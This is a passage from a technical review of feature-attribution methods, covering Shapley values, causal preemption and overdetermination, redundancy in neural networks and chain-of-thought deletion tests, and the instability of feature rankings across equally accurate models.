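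Huang and Marques-Silva prove that models like this exist for every number of features from four up, but do not show that they are common. For five features, their lower bound guarantees at least 15 functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, out of more than four billion possible. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose, so the true number may be far higher. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments in which publicly available classifiers also produced misleading rankings. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, in part because they count sets of features that should have no bearing on a feature's importance.

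These conflicts are errors only if "relevant" means belonging to a minimal sufficient set. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, had already argued that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets serve different purposes. In one of their examples, a rule scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. They treat a set of words as sufficient if deleting all the other words leaves the score unchanged.

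A review with both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9, and its only minimal sufficient set is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice" ranks above "very" even though only "very" is in the set. Camburu and colleagues accept both explanations as correct. The sufficient set describes how the rule handles the complete review, while the Shapley values also reflect how the rule would score the review if words were missing.

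A similar defence applies to the score of the alarm's switch. The score is positive because, averaged over the possible sensor readings, an alarm is more likely to sound when it is on. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence because no minimal change that would set off the alarm includes the switch, but that is only because the switch is already on. The score accurately measures this tendency, though their objection still holds against reading the top score as the reason the alarm is silent.

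Minimal sufficient sets can mislead too. Camburu and colleagues describe a rule that adds up the opinions in a beer review. The review praises the appearance (+1) and the smell (+0.6) and criticises the taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The rule uses all three opinions, but the minimal sufficient set contains only the words about appearance because the other two opinions cancel.

A sufficient set can also include a word that the model did not use. Another rule scores only taste, and attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect of the beer. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" applies only to smell. Deleting every word except "Tastes" and the second "amazing" leaves taste as the only aspect, so the rule attaches that "amazing" to taste, and the two words form a sufficient set for the taste score.

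### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers encountered the same difficulties when they tried to define causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that in David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis saw that an event can have a cause without causally depending on it. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and her partner, seeing her fire, does not shoot. Her shot caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because her partner would have shot the dictator if she had not.

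In preemption, one cause operates and stops a backup from operating, as when an assassin fires and her partner therefore holds back. If both fire at once and either bullet would have been fatal, the death is overdetermined. Lewis handled preemption by following the chain of events. The death depends on the bullet in flight, because by then the partner has already held back, and the bullet depends on the assassin who fired it. He thought overdetermination was a poor test for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about which shot was the cause.

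The two credit models match an example computer scientists use, in which lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. In one version either is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other the fire needs both. Under the definition Joseph Halpern proposed in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the lightning and the match together are the cause when either is enough, and each is a cause by itself when the fire needs both. His earlier definitions with Judea Pearl counted each as a cause in both versions.

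A related measure, responsibility, is 1 divided by the number of events that must change for the outcome to change. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates a responsibility of 1/2 for each event when either is enough to start the fire. The same formula gives 1 for each when the fire needs both. Unlike the Shapley values, these scores distinguish OR from AND.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example of preemption in lending. A program refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit, which is bad. If she were a man, the program would have checked her credit and refused her anyway. It would also have refused her if her credit were good, because she is a woman. Halpern's method identifies her gender as the cause by changing it while holding fixed the fact that she has not failed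 a credit check. The program then approves the loan.

This program maps inputs to decisions as an OR. A program that always checked both gender and credit and refused on either ground would have the same removal effects, Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets. All three give Alice's gender and her credit the same role, although her credit played no part in this program's decision. An auditor has to look at the program's internal steps to find out what it relied on.

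### Redundant causes inside neural networks

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network often change one component at a time and measure the effect on the output. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this method systematically misses redundant causes. If either of two neurons alone can push a third close to its maximum activation, switching off just one has little effect, so researchers may miss both. Training labels made by removing one item at a time have the same problem.

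Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination, because researchers can disable a component they have already found and see whether others begin to matter. With overdetermination, they have no known component to start from, and a large network has too many combinations of components to test. He recommends both switching active components off and switching inactive ones on.

This helps because, in the credit models, setting one flag to 1 from (0, 0) changes the output under OR but not under AND, while removing one flag from (1, 1) changes it under AND but not under OR. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to sort the connections in a language model. Connections that matter only on removal belong to AND relations, those that matter only on restoration belong to OR relations, and those that matter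 in both cases have additive effects.

Testing a component by removing it from the input and by adding it to a baseline takes little compute, but both tests can miss its effect. If a model outputs 1 when at least two of three flags are set, removing one flag from (1, 1, 1) doesn't change the output, and neither does adding one to (0, 0, 0).

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that when components had similar effects, those effects would usually add up, making each component detectable. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found stronger redundancy in a language model with a layer of specially designed logical units. Disabling a single unit barely changed the model's predictions, but disabling the whole block changed them by more than the sum of the individual effects.

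*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on each of a series of two-step questions. One question, whose answer was "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, required the model to identify Simba first. Copying in the neurons' values from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba" usually made the model prefer "Simba" here too. All 12 neurons together had this kind of effect on 10 questions for one small model, 10 for another and 8 for a third. On 3, 7 and 7 of those questions, respectively, two groups with no neuron in common could each produce the effect alone.

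So there is often no unique group of neurons that changes the answer. But this doesn't show that the original answer was overdetermined. If either of two changes can overturn an answer, the case is more like the AND model, whose prediction fails when either flag is cleared. The neurons' effects were also roughly additive, with only about 1% of pairs interacting noticeably, which fits Mueller's expectation.

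*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of how redundancy makes explanations ambiguous. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. Each candidate explanation is a circuit, a set of nodes that supposedly produces the output. A standard test sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass for both values of X. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B}, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them.

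Further interventions restore a unique answer. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it does not include A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A] in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. These interventions work because they give A and B different values, which never happens in normal operation, just as the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate the four credit models. The unique answer describes both pathways, so it does not select one of them as the reason. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

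### Deleting steps from a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test whether a model uses this reasoning by deleting parts of it. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence at a time to see whether the answer changed, and by keeping only one sentence to see whether it stayed the same. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time, and one sentence was enough to keep the answer the same 98.2% of the time, a pattern Basu and Chakraborty call decorative reasoning.

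They consider the objection that the reasoning might be redundant and not unused. If a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient alone, they argue that deleting one step can disrupt at most one route in k. The necessity score, which is the share of deletions that change the answer, should then be at most 1/k. For a score of 0.1%, they conclude that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a choice between "positive" and "negative". But their inequality implies the opposite limit:

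$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}$$

A score of 0.1% therefore allows at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to explain the score. If a model has two complete and separate routes, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so the necessity score is zero. The OR model's removal effects are zero for the same reason.

The high sufficiency score is also consistent with redundant reasoning steps. In one example, GPT-5.4 took five steps to judge the phrase "very, very slow", and most of them restated that the comment was negative. But both scores would be the same if the model had ignored its written reasoning and taken the answer directly from the review.

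Removing all the reasoning at once gives more information than removing one step. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 55 percentage points more accurate on school mathematics problems with reasoning than without it, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call the steps in such cases interchangeable, which is a form of the redundancy that they dismiss for GPT-5.4.

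Basu and Chakraborty's most extreme case is less reliable. Kimi-K2.5 gained 94 points on mathematics from reasoning, with a necessity score of about 1%. But without reasoning, it scored only 3% on the choice between "positive" and "negative", where guessing would score about 50%. It may have failed to give usable answers, although Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and saw no improvement.

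On the review task, DeepSeek-V3.2 was one point less accurate with reasoning than without it, so it probably didn't need the reasoning. The model may still have used the reasoning, because the review and the written reasoning could each have been sufficient for the answer. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer could test this. If the model changed its answer to match, that would show that the written reasoning can determine the answer, regardless of the deletion scores.

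## How training settles on one of several interchangeable features

The four credit models agree on every borrower, so a bank can't use the data to choose between them. Training still has to produce a particular one. Two features that can stand in for each other predict equally well, so the one the model uses often depends on the sample of rows or the random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices a training program makes.

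### Swapping two features inside a model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a general argument that equally good alternatives exist. Two features are exchangeable if swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. Take any model f, and let f′ be the model that reads the two features the other way round, so that f′(x1, x2) = f(x2, x1). Then

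$$\mathbb{E}[L(f'(X_1,X_2),Y)] = \mathbb{E}[L(f(X_2,X_1),Y)] = \mathbb{E}[L(f(X_1,X_2),Y)]$$

The first equality follows from the definition of f′. The second holds because swapping the columns does not change the distribution. The two models therefore have the same expected loss, and if the model class contains both, any Rashomon set that includes one also includes the other.

The swap also exchanges the features' attributions, so x2 has the same importance in f′ as x1 has in f. Caraker and colleagues consider a feature's importance in the model as a whole, such as the average size of its Shapley value over many cases. In the credit example, the swap turns the model "x1", with interventional scores of (1/2, 0), into the model "x2", with scores of (0, 1/2). It leaves "x1 OR x2" and "x1 AND x2" unchanged because those models already treat the flags alike.

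Most common model classes, including linear regressions, decision trees and neural networks, allow features to be swapped because they apply the same rules to every column. Exchangeability is harder to satisfy because it requires the features to be equally related to the outcome and to all the other features, which correlation alone does not guarantee.

### No single ranking for both models

The swapped pair leads to a short impossibility theorem about rankings of features. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attributions do. A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration, and complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. Suppose that two models f and f′ order a pair of features differently:

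$$\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f')$$

Then no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models. Suppose one were. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features higher, say j. Because it is stable, it also ranks j above k for f′. But f′ gives k the higher score, so a ranking faithful to f′ must put k above j, a contradiction. If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same contradiction arises with f. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

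The models "x1" and "x2" meet the theorem's condition under the interventional rule. They don't meet it under the conditional rule, but only because the flags are exact copies, so the rule gives both flags 1/4 in every model. For the earlier model f = x1 with Gaussian features and a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores have an average size of 0.50 for x1 and 0.36 for x2. Swapping the features reverses the order, so the theorem applies.

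The theorem does not affect the attribution of a single fixed model. The models "x1" and "x2" rank the features differently because they rely on different flags, and neither ranking is a mistake. Stability matters to someone who wants one ranking for all the good models. For exchangeable features, the reasonable ranking is a tie, which gives up completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores across many models, which brings exchangeable features close to a tie.

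The theorem's condition also doesn't depend on the size of the difference. Two features that swap scores of 0.51 and 0.49 between models satisfy it, as do two that swap 1 and 0. The theorem requires only that both models exist, so how often retraining leads from one to the other depends on the training method.

### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees. Each new tree fits the residuals, which are the errors left by the trees before it. At each split, the algorithm uses the available feature that reduces the error most. When two features are nearly interchangeable, tiny numerical differences determine the choice.

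Users often train each tree on a random subset of the rows or columns, so the choice among interchangeable features depends on the random seed. When Caraker and colleagues turned this randomness off in XGBoost, a popular boosting program, all 50 seeds gave identical models. The feature rankings differed again when they fixed the seed and trained on different samples of the rows.

In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the same researchers propose that the feature chosen first keeps an advantage. The first tree that splits on x1 removes some of the signal that x1 and x2 share. They argue that the remaining residuals slightly favour x1, so later trees keep choosing it. To test this, they simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, importance became increasingly concentrated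 on one feature within a group. This did not happen when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

The experiment is stronger evidence that training concentrates on one feature than for the proposed explanation of why. In a simplified form of boosting, each round adds a small multiple η of one standardised feature. A step on x1 reduces the residual's covariance with x1 by η, but reduces its covariance with x2 by only ηr, where r is the correlation between the features. The next step therefore favours x2, and the steps alternate between the two features. A lasting lead for one feature must come from something this simple version leaves out, such as the shape of the trees or noise in the sample.

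Overfitting may also contribute. In another test, which compared nine methods, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible feature rankings. Its prediction error was higher than an ordinary tuned model's at a correlation of 0.9 (0.73 compared with 0.61), and its rankings were less reproducible even when the features were uncorrelated.

Both the model seed and the data affect the importance scores. The researchers crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds, again at a correlation of 0.9. For tuned single models, the model seed accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores and the dataset for 38%.

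*The Attribution Impossibility* also predicts how uneven the scores become. If x1 wins the first split, the part of x2 that x1 does not already account for is x2 − r·x1, which has a variance of 1 − r². Caraker and colleagues assume that the two features then share the splits over T rounds in the ratio 1 to 1 − r²:

$$n_1 = \frac{T}{2-r^2} \qquad n_2 = \frac{(1-r^2)\,T}{2-r^2} \qquad \frac{n_1}{n_2} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

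At r = 0.9 and T = 100, x1 would get 84 splits and x2 would get 16. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the importance scores have the same ratio, which grows without limit as r approaches 1. The researchers compared this prediction with the splits in XGBoost models of 100 trees, trained with 30 seeds on simulated data whose features were correlated in groups of five.

| Ratio of splits | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
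|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, tree depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, tree depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, tree depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, tree depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The prediction fails where correlation is strongest. At r = 0.9, the predicted ratio is more than twice the measured ratio at every depth, and four times as large at depth 3. At depth 10, the splits are already uneven at r = 0.3, so most of that imbalance must have a cause other than correlation.

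Caraker and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that splitting a Gaussian feature once at its median captures only 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance. They therefore replace r² with αr² and estimate α as 0.60 for trees of depth 1. The corrected formula gives 1.95 at r = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. But the imbalance it predicts levels off at 2.5 as r approaches 1, instead of growing without limit.

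They also checked the original ratio in Lean, but they assumed the split counts as an axiom. The check therefore confirms the algebra, not that boosting divides splits this way. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the impossibility theorem does not depend on it.

### The lasso

The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. For two features it minimises

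$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\beta_1X_1-\beta_2X_2)^2\right] + \lambda\left(|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|\right)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Caraker and colleagues state that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group and gives the rest a weight of zero, so that the ratio of importance is infinite at any positive correlation. They didn't test this on data, and for exchangeable features it is false.

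Suppose that both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a positive weight β. Move an amount t of weight from x2 to x1, so that the weights become β + t and β − t. The penalty stays the same as long as neither weight changes sign, because the total is still 2β. The squared-error term rises by

$$(1-r)\,t^2$$

For any r below 1 this is positive unless t is zero, so equal weights are better than any other division of the same total. More generally, the objective is strictly convex when r is below 1, which means that it has only one minimum. If unequal weights (a, b) were the minimum, exchangeability would make (b, a) a minimum as well, and there cannot be two. The solution is therefore

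$$\beta_1=\beta_2=\frac{c-\lambda}{1+r}$$

where c is the covariance of each feature with the outcome and is larger than λ. If c is no larger than λ, both weights are zero. Neither case leaves exactly one feature. Caraker and colleagues' own analysis of linear models, elsewhere in the paper, finds that the loss has a curvature proportional to 1 − r in the direction that trades one feature for the other.

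The claim may come from a real difference between penalties. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, explains that strictly convex penalties, such as the elastic net's, draw the weights of correlated features together, while the lasso's penalty does not. The lasso's penalty doesn't push the weights apart either, because it is the same however a given total is divided between them, so the squared error determines the division.

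As r approaches 1, the squared error hardly distinguishes between divisions. At r = 0.99, moving all of x2's weight to x1 raises the objective by only 0.01β². If the features are exact copies, the increase is zero and every division is equally good. A small accident in the sample can then decide the matter. Let c1 and c2 be the features' covariances with the outcome in a particular sample, with c1 the larger. Solving for the two weights shows that the lasso drops x2 when

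$$c_1-c_2 \;\ge\; (1-r)(c_1-\lambda)$$

Suppose that c1 − λ is 0.5 and the outcome has a variance of 1. Eliminating x2 then requires a gap between the covariances of at least 0.25 at r = 0.5, but only 0.005 at r = 0.99. With 1,000 rows of Gaussian data, sampling noise alone would almost never eliminate one of two exchangeable features at r = 0.9. By a rough calculation, it would do so in about a quarter of samples at r = 0.99 and about 70% at r = 0.999. A stronger penalty makes elimination more likely because it reduces c1 − λ.

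Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a precise version of the common observation that the lasso keeps one feature from a highly correlated group. In their setting, the outcome depends on a hidden variable, which the analyst sees only through two noisy copies, and on a visible feature with a slightly weaker effect. As the penalty falls from a high value, features enter the model one at a time. In large samples, one of the copies enters first and the weaker feature second, and each copy has a probability of about 1/2 of entering first. The theorem assumes that the noise in the copies shrinks as the sample grows, so that their correlation tends to 1. It does not show that the same result holds at every positive correlation.

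This selection can distort a common measure of a feature's importance, the share of random subsamples in which the lasso keeps it. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 rows with ten noisy copies of an important hidden variable. Each copy was a better predictor than any of the other visible features, but the lasso kept different copies in different subsamples, so many weaker features had higher shares than the copies.

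The data in a fixed table usually determine which of several correlated features the lasso selects. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that if the feature values come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one. A different sample, however, changes which feature the lasso selects. *Random lasso* (2011) proposes to use this variation by collecting the features selected from different samples, on the expectation that together they will cover most of a correlated group.

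### Random forests and neural networks

A random forest also combines many decision trees, but it trains each on its own random sample of the rows and averages their outputs. No tree fits the residuals of another, so an early choice cannot influence later ones. If each tree is equally likely to choose either of two features, the ratio of their split counts approaches 1 as trees are added. With 100 trees of one split each, the counts would typically be around 55 and 45, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 trees, they would typically be around 5,050 and 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. Caraker and colleagues give the general form for T trees, a ratio of 1 plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T, but did not test it on data.

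Averaging over many trees may still favor one of two correlated features, because all the trees draw their rows from the same training table. If x1 happens to follow the outcome slightly better in that table, most of the trees may split on x1 rather than the other feature, however many trees there are. Averaging reduces the error of reading too much into the top score, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable when the scores are nearly equal. A forest may give two features importances of 0.51 and 0.49, and a forest trained on new data may reverse them.

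The random starting weights of a neural network can determine which of several interchangeable features it relies on most. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. If two features, x1 and x2, are equal in every row, the weights from them to the same unit always change by the same amount, so the difference between those weights stays the same throughout training. For example, a linear model might start with a weight of 0.3 on x1 and −0.1 on x2, and fit the data when its weights sum to 1. Training would add 0.4 to each weight, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting weights would swap the final ones. Methods that shrink the weights during training would reduce the difference.

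Real networks are harder to analyse, but their feature rankings do vary. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and compared how they ranked every pair of features. They counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate, a measure of how often the models disagree about the order, was above 10%. Of the 435 pairs, 380 (87%) were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost.

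The software only approximates a network's Shapley values, so the researchers also explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11% of feature pairs were unstable, so approximation error cannot explain most of the disagreement. Near-duplicate features cannot explain most of it either, because only 21 of the 435 pairs have a correlation above 0.9.

### How often the order changes

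The breast cancer data describe 569 tissue samples by measurements of their cell nuclei, such as radius, perimeter and area. Several of these measurements are nearly redundant. Caraker and colleagues calculate flip rates in two ways, as the share of models that give the less common order of two features and as the share of pairs of models that disagree on the order. Either way, the maximum is about 50%. Across 50 XGBoost models, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%, so their order was close to a coin toss.

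Each model in this experiment had its own seed and its own split of the data into training and test rows, so some of the disagreement may have come from scoring the features on different patients. When the researchers fixed the split and changed only the seed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, but the highest flip rate was still 51%.

Correlation alone does not predict which pairs flip. The radius and perimeter of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.99 but a flip rate of 36%, lower than that of perimeter and area. Mean area and mean concave points (a measure of dents in the outline of a nucleus) have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of 2%, because one is clearly more important than the other. In a set of Lending Club loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. For example, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86,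 but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions.

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is in 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset with different seeds and ranked the features by average absolute Shapley value on a fixed set of up to 500 rows. They then compared the rankings for every pair of features with a positive or negative correlation stronger than 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which feature in any such pair ranked higher. By this test, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%.

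The survey counted a dataset toward the 68% if it had at least one unstable pair of features, even if both were near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, which helps to explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, which the survey did not measure.

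Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models can miss a pair whose true flip rate is a little above 10%. But 20 models can also wrongly flag a pair whose true flip rate is below 10%. If each model has a 5% probability of reversing a pair's usual order, at least three of 20 will do so about 8% of the time. A dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably count as unstable even though none of them has a true flip rate above 10%.

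Another of their experiments did look at the top feature. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, 43% would get a different main reason for the denial depending on which model the lender used. Because the researchers chose the correlation, this figure shows how large the effect can be in such a case, not how often real lenders face it.

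## Measured disagreement between the explanations of equally accurate models

In Caraker and colleagues' simulated loans, 43% of denied applicants could get a different main reason from a different model, but the researchers had built the correlation between features into the data. Other researchers have trained many models on one dataset, kept those with about the same accuracy, and compared the top-ranked features in each model's attributions. Their findings range from close agreement to very little. The result depends on what differs between the models and on how researchers calculate and compare the attributions.

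### Networks that differ only in their random choices

Training a neural network usually involves randomly choosing the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which units to switch off temporarily (a technique called dropout that reduces overfitting). In a study reported in September 2026, Apicella and colleagues trained a pool of 100 networks for each kind of choice, varying only that choice, and a fourth pool in which all three varied. They did this for three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and two image datasets (Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs).

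In each pool, they kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best one, and tried ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then compared pairs of these networks on test cases where both predicted the same class. If A and B are the sets of k features with the highest attributions in the two networks, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

The researchers set k at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features and used four attribution methods. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Occlusion covers part of the input and measures the change in output, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's score backwards through the network. None of these methods requires random sampling, so noise in the calculation probably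 doesn't explain low overlap.

On tabular data, explanations generally overlapped least between networks with different starting weights, about as little as when starting weights, data order and dropout all varied. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more. On images, these differences were smaller. Apicella and colleagues plot the overlaps without tabulating them, so their main result is this ordering rather than a single figure for how much explanations differ.

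The researchers suggest several reasons for the smaller gap on images. One is that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. But two random lists of the top 10% overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are. Another suggested reason is that image networks learn similar low-level visual features whatever their starting weights. The experiment can't test this, because they used one type of network for the tables and another for the images.

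### Why more good models did not mean less agreement

On the tabular datasets, different starting weights usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets and also the lowest overlap between explanations, so smaller sets did not generally mean closer agreement. The size of a set here is the number of networks in the pool whose accuracy is close to that of the best one, so it depends on how widely accuracy varies. On the spoken letters, at the smallest batch size, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points with different starting weights and 0.9 with different dropout. The wider spread left fewer networks within the tolerance, but those few could still be very different from each other.

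A hundred copies of one network would form the largest possible set, but their explanations would agree perfectly, whereas the explanations of just two credit models, "x1" and "x2", would disagree completely about which flag matters. The networks that differed only in data order or dropout all started from the same weights, so training may have led them to similar solutions.

Apicella and colleagues also measured ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two networks in the set predict different classes. Adding a network to a set can raise or lower the average overlap, but it can never lower the ambiguity. Even so, on the tabular datasets, the larger sets from data order and dropout had lower ambiguity than the smaller sets from different starting weights. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and was mostly below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Measuring overlap only where two networks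 predict the same class therefore matters, because some differences in attribution would otherwise come from different predictions.

### Earlier evidence

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel reported in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022) that models with nearly identical overall performance can give conflicting explanations of the same decision.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues then compared larger numbers of models in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023). They trained 100 small networks on each of three tables and 20 on news articles, changing only the starting weights. They kept every network within five percentage points of the best. This left 99 networks for the table of dry beans, 100 for breast cancer, 51 for radar signals and all 20 for the news articles.

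The networks' predicted probabilities were almost indistinguishable, with an average distance between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Müller and colleagues used five attribution methods to compare the networks' most important features on inputs where the networks predicted the same label. The explanations were very diverse in most cases, and they concluded that this diversity makes it harder to use explanations to learn about the data.

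### Ten good models on each of 81 datasets

Wang and colleagues, who reviewed how business researchers interpret SHAP scores, also tested how much the scores depend on the model. They simulated 81 datasets, one for each combination of four properties with three settings each: the number of features, the strength of correlation, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, which had test accuracies within 3% of one another, from families that included boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. They ranked the features in each model by average absolute SHAP value.

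In a 20-feature dataset that the researchers chose as an illustration, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Across all 81 datasets, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank averaged about 10% of the number of features, or about two places for a dataset with 20 features, although some gaps were much larger.

These rankings describe whole datasets, and the models did not have to agree on individual predictions. Models within a 3% tolerance may also differ in quality. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that each extra five percentage points of accuracy raised the share of cases in which SHAP gave the right direction for a feature's effect by about ten points. Some of the ten models may therefore have ranked features differently because they had learned the simulated relationships less well.

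Agreement between the models' feature rankings was nevertheless a useful sign of whether to trust a ranking. The SHAP ranking tended to be closer to the true one on datasets where the ten models ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.79. How often the models agreed in their predictions was almost unrelated to how close the SHAP ranking was to the true one (0.09).

### Gene lists that depend on the penalty

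The models being compared can differ in one chosen setting rather than at random. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) varied the strength of the penalty on the squared weights of logistic regressions. These models distinguished tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, and were trained on 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal ones. A penalty on squared weights gives exactly one best solution for each strength, even when features are exact copies. Bensmail tried 100 strengths on each of 100 splits of the data, so within a split only the strength changed.

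The models had an average accuracy of 98.4%. Strongly penalised models were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly penalised ones, and did better in 96 of the 100 splits. This difference is well within Bensmail's tolerance of one point, but it is consistent enough that someone with a stricter tolerance could prefer the strongly penalised models. When Bensmail averaged each model's attributions over 200 patients, the explanations from the strongest and weakest penalties shared about 34 of their top 50 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 splits, but never for weakly penalised ones.

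Researchers often try a range of penalties, called a grid, and some average the resulting explanations. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this twice on the same splits, once with a grid centred on strong penalties and once with a grid centred on weak ones. Each reported the 50 genes with the largest average attributions. Twelve genes typical of weakly penalised models appeared in none of the reports from the strong-penalty grid, but each appeared in roughly 40% to 100% of those from the weak-penalty grid. The average accuracy of the models in the two grids differed by only 0.06 percentage points.

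The simulated researchers then removed 25 genes that were important across the whole range of penalties and shortlisted ten others for laboratory work. The two shortlists shared an average of 2.4 genes, but the two grids were far apart. With more ordinary grids, which both covered the middle of the range, the shortlists shared an average of 7.9 genes.

Other models trained on the same data agreed much more closely. Bensmail trained 100 boosted-tree models on each split, changing only the random seed. Their SHAP attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means two explanations give the features the same relative scores. So even when many equally accurate models exist, a given way of retraining may not produce different explanations.

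### Differences between models, methods and repeated runs

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because they come from different models, different attribution methods, or separate runs on the same model of a method that uses random samples. Müller and colleagues measured these three kinds of disagreement separately.

For the third, they explained the same network's prediction for the same case ten times. One of their methods was KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear regression to the model's outputs for random subsets of the features. On the breast cancer data, the average distance between repeated explanations was about 83,000 with 25 subsets (the default in the software they used), 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. The first figure is probably so large because 25 subsets are too few to determine scores for all 30 features.

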